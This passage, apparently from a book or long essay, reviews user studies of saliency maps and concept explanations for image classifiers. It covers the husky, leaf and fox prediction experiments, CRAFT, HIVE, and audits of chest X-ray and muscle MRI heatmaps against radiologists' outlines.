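Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for a new photograph. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) bases an experiment on this idea. The experiment avoids a weakness of the caption study, in which workers were right 52% of the time but the researchers could only approximate the correct answers. In a prediction task, the correct answer is whatever the classifier outputs.

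### Fifteen photographs to learn from

The researchers recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person worked with one two-class classifier. In each of three rounds, they studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones.

Eight groups of about 30 people studied each classifier. Six groups saw a saliency map with every training photograph, and each of these groups saw maps made by a different method. The seventh group saw only the photographs and the answers. The eighth saw control maps of the older kind, which mark whatever stands out in a scene, regardless of the classifier. If these maps had helped too, the benefit might have come from people paying closer attention to any photograph with a coloured patch on it.

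Participants saw no maps during the tests, because a map can reveal the classifier's output. A method that coloured every photograph labelled "wolf" by the classifier red and every one labelled "husky" blue would let people predict the labels perfectly without learning how the classifier works.

Colin and colleagues measure the usefulness of a method by dividing one group's accuracy by another's:

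$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new photograph $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ photographs with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied the same photographs without maps. After the first round with Grad-CAM and the husky classifier, for example, accuracy was 77.6% with maps and 55.7% without, a ratio of 1.39. The overall score combines the three rounds, and a score of 1 means that the maps made no difference.

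### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The first classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background of the photograph, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. It misclassified half of the photographs in the study, so a person who named the animal would have predicted its output no better than chance. The second sorted leaves with similar outlines from two plant families, leaving finer clues such as the veins and the edge of the leaf to tell them apart. The third was a standard ImageNet network that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes, and half of its answers were also wrong.

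| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People predicted the husky classifier's outputs significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than without maps. By the third round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. This supports the earlier finding that maps can expose a shortcut in the background, and it is stronger evidence because these participants had to apply the rule to new photographs.

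For the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no maps. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may suit snow better than leaf veins, but with 30 people per group, the difference between 1.10 and 1.13 is too small to rank the methods. The advantage over no maps also shrank with practice, since the maps largely helped people learn sooner what they could learn from the examples alone. After the first round, people with gradient maps scored 83.2% and people without maps scored 70.1%. After the third, the scores were 82.4% and 78.6%.

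For the foxes, no method helped. Most of the groups with maps did slightly worse than the group without them, though not significantly so.

Based on the control groups, Colin and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, since the control maps lowered the score only a little for huskies and foxes and raised it slightly for leaves. But the control groups make it unlikely that the benefit for huskies came from extra attention.

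### Two foxes with the same bright patch

The researchers tested whether three properties of the maps could explain the fox result. They measured faithfulness with the deletion test and complexity by how well the map compressed as a JPEG file. Neither distinguished the foxes from the other two data sets. They also compared the highlighted regions of the two classes, using a program that approximates human judgements of visual similarity. The maps were less useful when these regions looked more alike, and for the foxes they looked very similar.

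This fits the limitation that maps show which region of an image matters to the classifier but not which feature of that region matters. In the husky photographs, a person can look at the highlighted region, see snow or grass, and work out the rule. But if the maps highlight the ears of both foxes, a person learns that ears matter but not whether pointed or rounded ears lead the classifier to answer "kit fox".

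However, the correlation rests on six methods and three data sets, and the data sets differ in more than the similarity of the highlighted regions. The husky classifier follows a simple rule. A network with a thousand classes may confuse two kinds of fox for a different reason in each photograph, in which case fifteen examples could hardly teach anyone to predict its mistakes, however good the explanation. An explanation that also shows what the classifier responds to would help to determine whether this difference or the similarity of the regions accounts for the correlation.

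### Concepts that a program finds

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) developed such an explanation, CRAFT, and tested it on the same three tasks. Unlike TCAV, CRAFT finds its concepts automatically.

The program collects photographs that the classifier assigns to one class, cuts them into many smaller pieces called crops, and records a layer's activations for each crop. It averages each channel over all positions, so that a crop becomes a list with one number per channel. The lists form a table $A$, which the program approximates as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

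$$(U, W) = \underset{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}{\arg\min}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|A - UW^\top\big\|_F^2.$$

The double bars with the $F$ denote the size of the error, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each column of $W$ describes a concept by its typical activations, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. If a layer has three channels and the program finds the concepts (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3), then a crop with the activations (2, 5, 3) contains two units of the first concept and one of the second. No amount can be negative, so concepts can only be added together.

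To find out how much a concept matters, the program multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and passes them through the rest of the network. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the network's output and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the average variation that remains when only concept $i$ changes. Unlike a TCAV score, the index depends on the size of a concept's effect, and it includes effects that arise only in combination with other concepts.

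For each concept, CRAFT shows the image crops in which it is strongest, its importance, and a heatmap of where it appears in a given photograph. One network had labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT traced this to two concepts that Fel and colleagues call "dirt" and "ski pants". Photographs of shovels often show people clearing snow in ski pants. The researchers named the concepts themselves, because CRAFT doesn't supply names.

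CRAFT was very useful for the huskies, scoring 1.53 compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM. In the last round, people using CRAFT correctly predicted 95.5% of the outputs. A version without the heatmaps scored 1.38, so people benefited from seeing where the concepts appeared as well as what they were. ACE, the older concept-finding method that had trouble isolating the hospital tag, scored 1.15.

The results for the other classifiers are less impressive. CRAFT scored 1.15 for the leaves, compared with 1.13 for the two best saliency methods, and people did slightly better with SmoothGrad in the final round. The scores for the saliency methods are identical to those in the earlier study, so these small differences may also reflect different groups of recruits.

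For the foxes, CRAFT scored 0.87 and ACE 0.78, both worse than no explanation. This counts against the idea that people failed only because the maps did not show what mattered. The concepts may have been too broad, such as "ear" when the classifier responds to the size of the ear. Or the network may confuse the two species in a way that follows no rule a person could learn from a few examples.

CRAFT can split a broad concept into narrower ones by repeating the analysis at an earlier layer. In a separate test, people tried to find the odd one out among five image crops, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy rose from 61% for the original concepts to 67% for the narrower ones among 37 laypeople, and from 70% to 75% among 36 machine-learning experts, though the experts' improvement was not statistically significant. People can therefore see what most of the crops have in common,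 but recognising a group of crops is much easier than predicting a classifier.

### Fifty sorted pictures as an explanation

Colin and colleagues compared maps with a few photographs and answers. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) set a higher standard, with a grid of 50 pictures as their simplest explanation. The grid had five columns, ordered by class score from "very certain" of one class through "unsure" to "very certain" of the other.

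The researchers created the pictures so they could check the answers. Each picture shows an abstract animal made of eight blocks. The animal is either a "Peeky", with one pair of legs moved inwards, or a "Stretchy", with the legs moved outwards. In the training data, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also related to the class. The researchers changed one attribute at a time and confirmed that the classifier relied mainly on the legs, less on colour and still less on shape. Changes to the background or the animal's posture had no consistent effect.

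The main study had 240 participants, but the researchers excluded 48 who had copied their answers or misunderstood the task, leaving 192. Each person saw the sorted grid, concepts that a program had found by a method related to CRAFT's, or counterfactuals. A counterfactual here is a series of pictures in which a program gradually alters the animal until the classifier's answer changes. Participants said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

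| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Shape of the blocks | yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | no | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | no | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

People who saw the concepts scored below the 50% that guessing would have given, so the concepts misled them. About two thirds of them thought colour and shape were irrelevant, and four fifths thought the background mattered. The display marked each concept as a region in five example pictures, and these regions often covered the whole animal or more. One participant had expected only the legs and part of the spine to be highlighted if the legs were relevant. Others noted that a highlighted animal could mean that colour, shape or rotation mattered.

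Sixt and colleagues designed the pictures to be difficult for methods that highlight regions, and they predicted before the study that the concepts would do badly. The concepts they used also correlated only weakly with the class score, at 0.21 to 0.34, and CRAFT might have found better ones. But the difficulty of the pictures is realistic, since a zebra's stripes and outline overlap just as the colour and shape of these animals do. CRAFT's large success came with huskies, where the shortcut was in a different part of the photograph from the animal.

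The sorted grid did about as well as the counterfactuals overall, even though it requires no explanation method. It did worse for colour, which many people dismissed as irrelevant because they had found blue animals in both classes, as if a relevant attribute had to separate the classes perfectly. The grid's overall performance raises a doubt about the husky result, because the people without maps in that study had only fifteen photographs to learn from. With fifty, sorted by score, more of them might have noticed the snow.

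### Accepting or rejecting an answer

A developer may want to predict a classifier's answers, but its users more often need to know whether a particular answer is right. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 non-experts check a standard network's answers. Half checked labels for ImageNet photographs of many kinds, and the other half checked breed labels for photographs of dogs. For each photograph, they saw the network's label and confidence and decided whether the label was correct.

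One group received nothing else. Two other groups also saw a heatmap, one from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence high. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the network being explained. The last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that most resembled the new one, according to the network's activations. The table shows the percentage of labels people accepted for unaltered photographs, half of which the network had mislabelled.

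| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday classes, correct labels | Everyday classes, wrong labels | Dogs, correct labels | Dogs, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85.6 | 39.2 | 75.1 | 58.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1 | 40.6 | 77.9 | 60.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7 | 39.7 | 79.0 | 67.5 |
| Conspicuous object | 83.8 | 39.6 | 71.2 | 53.8 |
| Similar examples | 89.3 | 36.7 | 79.6 | 67.0 |

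For the dog images, heatmaps from the network made people accept more labels, both correct and wrong. Extremal Perturbation raised acceptance of correct labels by 4 percentage points and of wrong labels by 9. A heatmap on the dog's head looks reasonable whether or not the network has named the right breed. Showing people photographs of similar examples had almost the same effect, because people who cannot tell two breeds apart will find a photograph of the wrong one convincing.

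With everyday classes, the heatmaps hardly changed how many wrong labels people accepted, but the similar examples helped people reject a few more. The examples helped even though every group had already seen three random photographs of the predicted class before each question. Accuracy was also higher with similar examples among eleven machine-learning researchers. The six who saw them averaged 77% and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68%, but these groups are very small.

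Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do with the normal mixture of easy and hard photographs, where heatmaps look better. For everyday classes, accuracy rose from 84.8% with confidence alone to as much as 88.8% with a heatmap. Most of these photographs are easy ones that the network labels correctly, so people who accept more labels do better. With Grad-CAM, people accepted 98% of these correct labels instead of 92%, which helps in routine work, but they became no better at spotting mistakes.

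For dogs, a rule that accepted every label with at least 50% confidence was right 81.1% of the time. People who saw only the confidence, or the confidence and a heatmap, did worse than the rule.

### Convincing maps for wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 related studies with 50 people each. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanation instead of recognising the object. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. For bird photographs with Grad-CAM maps, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

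The researchers also tested three classifiers with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the photograph, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare regions with stored patches from training photographs. People who saw these explanations believed between 54% and 64% of the wrong predictions.

Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias. Their participants clearly tended to believe the predictions, but the cause is unclear because no group judged predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the class names were hidden. Nguyen and colleagues did include this comparison. Their participants accepted 58% of the wrong dog breeds without a map, and heatmaps from the network raised that by 2 to 9 percentage points. A map can therefore make the problem worse, but much of the willingness to believe a classifier exists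 without one.

In the main task of *HIVE*, people saw four possible classes for one photograph, each with its own explanation, and tried to choose the correct class. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The maps for correct predictions evidently looked different from the rest in a way people could use, but the maps gave them almost no help when the classifier was wrong.

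People also tried to identify the class the classifier had chosen. BagNet's heatmaps are enough to work this out, because the classifier adds up the values in each one and chooses the class with the highest total. But people picked that class for only 50.4% of the correct predictions for birds and 30.0% of the wrong ones. Adding up a heatmap by eye is hard, as the workers in the caption study also found.

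*HIVE* is less conclusive about the classifiers that compare patches. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants had to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that the display hid the activation values the classifiers use. Kim and colleagues had simplified these displays after pilot studies because showing all 511 of ProtoTree's decision points would have overwhelmed people. The simplification was sensible, but it meant they tested an incomplete explanation.

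The participants still valued explanations. On average, they would have switched to a classifier without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

### Scores that do not need people

Testing a map on people takes time, so developers usually rely on automatic scores such as the deletion test, which removes the highlighted pixels first. Colin and colleagues found at most a weak, and possibly negative, relationship between this score and usefulness. For the huskies and leaves, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful to people.

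Other scores measure whether a map falls on the object. In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its brightest point lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Nguyen and colleagues compared this score and two measures of overlap with the accuracy of people who used the maps. For Grad-CAM and everyday classes, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22, so the scores accounted for at most 5% of the variation in accuracy. For dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship either.

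The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues covers only photographs that the network labelled correctly, so it can't show whether maps with good pointing scores help people notice the network's mistakes. They probably don't, because a map for the wrong breed can point to the dog just as accurately as a map for the right one. When the aim is to help people, neither kind of score can replace a test with people.

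### Sixty-eight studies

The psychologist Romy Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024) reviews 68 experiments and interviews on saliency maps and human performance. Of the 47 studies that compared showing people maps with giving them no explanation, 55.3% found some benefit, 70.2% found no effect in some respect, and 29.8% found some harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study can have several results. The experiment by Colin and colleagues, for instance, found a benefit for huskies and none for foxes.

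These figures show how often researchers reported each result, not how large the effects were. Müller deliberately included studies with small samples or no statistical analysis, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests. At least 62% tested people without special expertise, and about 9% tested experts on the subject of the images. The count is therefore a poor guide to what a trained specialist would gain from a map, but it is good evidence that maps do not always help people.

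Müller explains some of the disagreement by separating tasks about the AI from tasks about the image. Predicting a classifier's output or finding a shortcut it relies on is a task about the AI. In a task about the image, people want to know what the photograph shows and use the classifier's output only as advice. Müller puts the study by Nguyen and colleagues in the second group, since a person who knows dogs can reject a wrong breed without knowing how the network works.

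The maps helped more often in tasks about the AI, but usually only when the classifier was wrong. This makes sense for a prediction task, because people can often predict a correct answer by recognising the animal, and need the map only when the classifier's answer differs from their own. In tasks about the image, the maps usually helped only when the classifier was right, which fits people's greater readiness to accept its labels. The choice of saliency method made surprisingly little difference. Müller adds that the same instruction can require different kinds of thinking. To "predict the output", people may need to find one shortcut, as with the huskies, or understand several unrelated mistakes, as perhaps with the foxes.

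### Experiments since the review

Several studies published after Müller's literature search of February 2024 ask people for their opinion of a map. She had excluded such studies because opinions and performance often diverge. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from differently trained networks on whether they gave enough information and made the students trust the classification. In an online study for *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people marked the part of a painting that mattered for a label such as "convex mirror", then ranked seven heatmaps. Both designs measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

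*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses a task with a correct answer. Its 200 participants looked at heatmaps of photographs with at least two objects and said which class the model was focusing on, without knowing which class each map was for. This is a fair test of whether a map separates a cat from a dog, which guided backpropagation failed to do. But separate objects are the easy case for a map, and the task does not test whether a map can distinguish two properties of one object.

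The closest successor to the prediction task is in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which tests individual features that a program has found in a network's activations. It used two features, one that responded to bare branches and one that responded to water. Each of 21 initial participants saw five photographs that strongly activated a feature, with a score for each patch, and described what the feature responded to. The participants then predicted the patch scores for ten photographs. Someone with only a vague idea of "water" will struggle to say whether wet sand or a reflection counts, so the task tests the name given to the feature as well as the pictures used to show it.

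The researchers discarded the responses of people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "an object part". This removes careless answers, but it may also remove answers from people who looked carefully and could not tell what the pictures had in common. If so, any average from the remaining participants would overstate how well people in general understand such features.

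## Chest X-ray heatmaps read by radiologists

Many of the lay people who accepted a classifier's wrong dog breed labels probably could not have named the right breeds, so they had little to check a heatmap against. A radiologist can usually see where the disease is on a chest X-ray and outline it, so researchers can measure how well a heatmap matches the outline. But the outline only shows where the disease is, and the classifier may have based its prediction on another part of the image.

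### Seven methods and a second set of outlines

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared saliency maps with radiologists. Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* calls it the first such comparison to cover several conditions. The researchers used networks that give a separate probability for each finding and were trained on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They examined ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, lung lesions, and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. The seven saliency methods were Integrated Gradients, LRP, occlusion, Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, and two relatives of Grad-CAM.

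Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test X-rays. Three others then outlined them independently, and their agreement with the first two served as a human benchmark. A heatmap's low score would be hard to judge without this benchmark, because radiologists also differ about where a finding ends. Their agreement was highest for enlarged hearts, where the overlap was still only 0.72 out of 1.

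To measure overlap, a program kept only the brighter part of each heatmap, which left a region $H$. It compared this with the radiologists' region $R$ using intersection over union, or IoU, which divides the area the two regions share by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H \cup R|}.$$

The researchers also calculated a hit rate, which scores only the brightest pixel, as the pointing game does.

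Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, so the researchers compared it with the benchmark. On average, its overlap was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. Lung lesions had the largest gaps, at 76% and 66%. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was more than twice the radiologists'. This is limited evidence that Grad-CAM located consolidation better, because the edges of such areas are often vague and the two groups of radiologists may have drawn them quite differently. Grad-CAM's hit rate was also not significantly better than the radiologists' for any finding.

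Overlap was worst for findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape. In the researchers' regressions, IoU rose by about 0.57 from the smallest example of a finding to the largest, and fell by about 0.43 from the least elongated to the most.

They suspect that the cause is Grad-CAM's coarse grid. X-rays are usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each of the 14 by 14 cells covers a square about 143 pixels wide. Suppose a square lesion 100 pixels wide lies within one cell. If the map highlights exactly that cell, the IoU is $100^2/143^2 \approx 0.49$. If it highlights a block of four cells that includes that one, the IoU is only 0.12, even though the map highlights the right place. But the grid is probably not the whole explanation, because the hit rate, which doesn't depend on the size of the highlighted region, was also poor for lung lesions.

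### What a poor overlap can mean

Suppose a classifier reports a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, and the heatmap highlights a chest tube instead of the area the radiologist outlined. The saliency method may have failed, or the classifier may have learned that patients with a tube often have a pneumothorax, because doctors insert tubes to treat it. In the second case, the heatmap faithfully shows that the classifier relies on a shortcut. The heatmap's overlap with the radiologist's outline is equally poor in both cases, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to replace the saliency method or retrain the classifier.

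Saporta and colleagues describe both possibilities, and a third in which the classifier and the method are both at fault. They worry most that a flawed map might lead people to reject a classifier that uses the right area. They cannot tell whether the classifiers or the saliency methods failed in their own study. Rajpurkar told Eurasia Review that saliency maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". That seems right whichever failed, because a doctor who sees a highlight in the wrong place can't tell whether to distrust the diagnosis or the heatmap.

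The classifier scored 0.969 at separating X-rays with and without support devices, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the brightest point of the heatmap fell on a device only 35.5% of the time. Grad-CAM's grid may be too coarse to locate thin tubes and wires, or the classifier may also use other signs that a patient is seriously ill, since such patients are more likely to have devices.

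A radiologist's outline may also be a poor standard for judging which evidence a classifier used. Saporta and colleagues note that radiologists recognise a pneumothorax partly by the absence of the normal lung pattern near the edge of the chest. Radiologists can outline the area where the pattern is missing, but a classifier might compare that area with the healthy lung on the other side. A map that highlighted the healthy lung would then be faithful, even though the healthy lung lies outside the outline.

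Good overlap is ambiguous too. The heart is in about the same place in every frontal X-ray, so a program could always highlight that area and its heatmaps would overlap well with enlarged hearts, even if it never examined the X-rays.

Covering parts of the X-ray can help distinguish between these explanations. If the classifier's output hardly changes when a researcher covers the outlined area but falls when she covers the tube, the map that highlighted the tube was correct. The covering itself may affect the output, as with occlusion, but this test measures the classifier's behaviour, which overlap does not.

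### Clinicians and biased predictions

A faithful map of a faulty classifier should help doctors, because the highlight would be visibly in the wrong place. Sarah Jabbour, Wiens, Sjoding and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised study in the medical journal *JAMA*. Regulators had recently called for medical AI to include explanations to limit the harm from its errors, but the researchers noted that nobody had established whether this worked.

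According to The Hospitalist, the participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states, not radiologists. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Everyone read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be the cause. Two cases came without AI predictions to establish a baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023), and six came with them (AHRQ PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024).

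Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not reduce this loss. The 4.4-point gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it is not evidence for heatmaps in particular.

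The heatmaps did reveal the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of patients over 80, for whom the heatmaps highlighted low bone density, which is irrelevant to the cause of respiratory failure. Like the students in the husky experiment, the clinicians saw a highlight on the wrong part of the image, but it did not help the clinicians recover their accuracy.

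The difference may lie in the task. The students were judging the classifier, whereas the clinicians were diagnosing a patient. In Müller's terms, diagnosis is a task about the image, and maps usually don't help with such tasks if the classifier is wrong. The heatmaps may also have been harder to interpret than highlighted snow. A bright patch over the ribs isn't labelled "low bone density", and since the ribs overlap the lungs in a chest X-ray, a clinician might assume that the patch marked the lung. Both explanations are guesses, and to test them researchers would have to ask the participants what they thought each heatmap marked.

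Radiologists, who interpret X-rays every day, might have done better than these clinicians, but there is little evidence about how explanations affect specialists at work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026), a review of 14 studies on breast imaging, found none that measured how explanations affected the people reading the images or their workflow. Five judged the explanations only by whether they looked plausible.

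### Heatmaps that match the average patient

Researchers led by Parameswari Krishnamurthy at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad (IIIT Hyderabad) compared heatmaps with what a program could draw without looking at the X-ray. The medical-imaging conference MICCAI accepted their audit for 2026. The New Indian Express reports that they tested four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5), which take an image and text as input and write text in reply.

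The researchers compared the models' heatmaps with radiologists' markings on three public data sets and an additional sample of patients with pneumothorax. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped best with the markings, followed by MedGemma's and then those of the two LLaVA models. According to iXBT's *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*, a Russian news report, the researchers also compared the heatmaps with simple anatomical templates made from averaged data.

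One way to make such a template is to overlay many patients' outlines of the same finding and calculate the share that include each position. If fluid around the lungs appears at the base of the lung in most patients, the template will be bright there. It will overlap fairly well with the next typical patient's outline, even though it contains no information about that patient. Like the edge detector in the randomisation tests, the template doesn't use the network, but it doesn't use the patient's X-ray either.

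For typical cases, the models' heatmaps were no more accurate than the templates. High overlap in these cases is therefore weak evidence that a model has located the disease on a particular X-ray, because it may only have highlighted where the disease usually is. In atypical cases, where the finding differed markedly from the average, the heatmaps of MAIRA-2 and MedGemma seemed to follow the individual image. These cases are a better test, and a radiologist would also need more help with them, since she already knows to check the usual places.

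Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, found a similar pattern when they tested how well general-purpose and medical models locate disease in chest X-rays. GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed position in the body but did poorly on those whose position varies. MedGemma did worst on all findings, although it came second of four in the Hyderabad audit, so a model's ranking evidently depends on the task and on the other models compared.

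### Why a vision-language model is not a plain classifier

Saporta and colleagues studied classifiers that receive an X-ray and return a probability for each finding on a fixed list. A vision-language model also receives text, which may affect the heatmap. Syed Faizan, the audit's principal investigator, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. When the researchers removed diagnostic information, the heatmaps located the disease less accurately. A model that has the word "effusion" can use what it has learned about where effusions usually appear, which might explain why its heatmaps resemble a template. A classifier without text input can also learn from its training images where a finding usually appears.

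Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested both kinds of system in *Attention Without Grounding*. They compared heatmaps with radiologists' boxes and outlines, including 643 outlines from CheXlocalize, a collection that Saporta's group released. They also covered the X-rays patch by patch and recorded which patches changed the system's prediction. This second test is relevant to the two explanations for poor overlap because it can show that a heatmap misrepresents how the system made its prediction, even if the heatmap falls on the disease.

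Two plain classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed, with heatmaps that did significantly better than shuffled ones on every measure. The vision-language models failed, and Sadanandan and Behzadan describe these models' heatmaps as "reassuring but not faithful". The classifiers' result is consistent with that of Saporta and colleagues, since a heatmap can be much better than a shuffled one and still much worse than a radiologist. It also means that the poor results for vision-language models should not count against heatmaps of plain classifiers.

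### The model that two radiologists preferred

The Hyderabad researchers also showed heatmaps for 124 cases to two radiologists, who rated MedGemma's higher than MAIRA-2's, although MAIRA-2's had better overlap. The researchers suggest that radiologists may find a broad heatmap more useful than one that fits the lesion tightly, because they need to examine the area around an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends.

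The two rankings can differ. For example, suppose a lesion covers 4 squares of a grid. One heatmap highlights 4 squares, 2 of them on the lesion, so its IoU is 2/6, or 0.33. Another highlights 16 squares, including the whole lesion, so its IoU is 4/16, or 0.25. The first has the higher IoU but misses half of the lesion, so a radiologist who uses the heatmap to decide where to look would have good reason to prefer the second.

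The overlap score also depends on human judgement, though it may look more objective than the radiologists' opinion because a program calculates it. One person drew the outline, and another decided that every highlighted square outside it should count as an error. The radiologists applied a different standard, probably with a different use in mind. There were only two of them, so their preference may reflect personal taste more than the needs of the profession.

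Neither ranking measures faithfulness. Sadanandan and Behzadan included three variants of MedGemma-4B in their tests, and none passed. Their heatmaps may have differed in kind from those in the audit, but the results suggest that specialists can prefer a model's heatmaps even when they don't show what drives its answers.

### Seven radiologists and five maps

The radiologists in the Hyderabad audit rated the heatmaps, but ratings reveal little about how a person interprets a bright area. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) also asked radiologists for comments in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*. They trained a network on 1,371 magnetic resonance images to recognise distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases, and it was correct about 95% of the time. Seven radiologists with one to nine years of experience outlined the affected areas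 on five of the images, then commented on the network's heatmaps for them.

The table shows the fraction of each heatmap's total brightness that fell inside a reference outline drawn by a senior radiologist.

| Heatmap | Reference outline | Lowest of the seven radiologists | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
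| 5 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.84 |

The fifth heatmap looks excellent or useless depending on which radiologist's outline is used. One radiologist's outlines gave the highest score for all five heatmaps, probably because they were generous. Larger outlines tend to score higher on this measure, and one drawn around the entire image would score 1. On average, less than half of what this radiologist marked lay inside the reference outline, the lowest share among the seven radiologists.

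The radiologists' comments also conflicted, with some calling the maps "too generic" and others "incomplete". They seem to have disagreed about what the bright areas meant. One comment praised maps that "identify the healthier part of the muscle", and another complained that a map covered only some of the healthy tissue. The reference outlines, however, marked diseased tissue. The doctor who saw TCAV scores for retinal images could object to a finding by name, but these radiologists first had to decide whether red meant healthy or diseased, and they could not work this out from their training.

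The study had seven readers and five images, too few to show how common such disagreements are, and Abbaspour Onari and colleagues call for a larger and more diverse panel. Most of the readers were residents and clinical researchers, so more senior radiologists might agree more often.

None of the seven agreed that the heatmaps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model and two said they tended to distrust it, despite its high accuracy. This could be the outcome Saporta and colleagues feared, where people reject a good classifier because of a bad map.

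Another test in the study gives some support to this interpretation. The researchers blurred each image step by step, once starting with the most highlighted areas and once with the least highlighted. If the map were faithful, the network's confidence should have fallen much faster in the first case. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average difference was only 0.002, so the highlighted areas were on average no more important to the network than the rest. But diseased muscle often appears as a bright area in these images, and a large bright area stays bright when blurred, so the network may have relied on the highlighted muscle and the blurring may have left enough of it visible.

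## Where human judgement enters concept explanations

A doctor can read a TCAV score for "microaneurysm" without deciding what a bright patch on a retina means. But someone first has to choose the photographs that define the concept, the photographs to contrast them with and the layer to measure, and each choice can change the score. Some programs find concepts automatically, but a person then has to work out what they mean.

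### One network and two sets of labelled photographs

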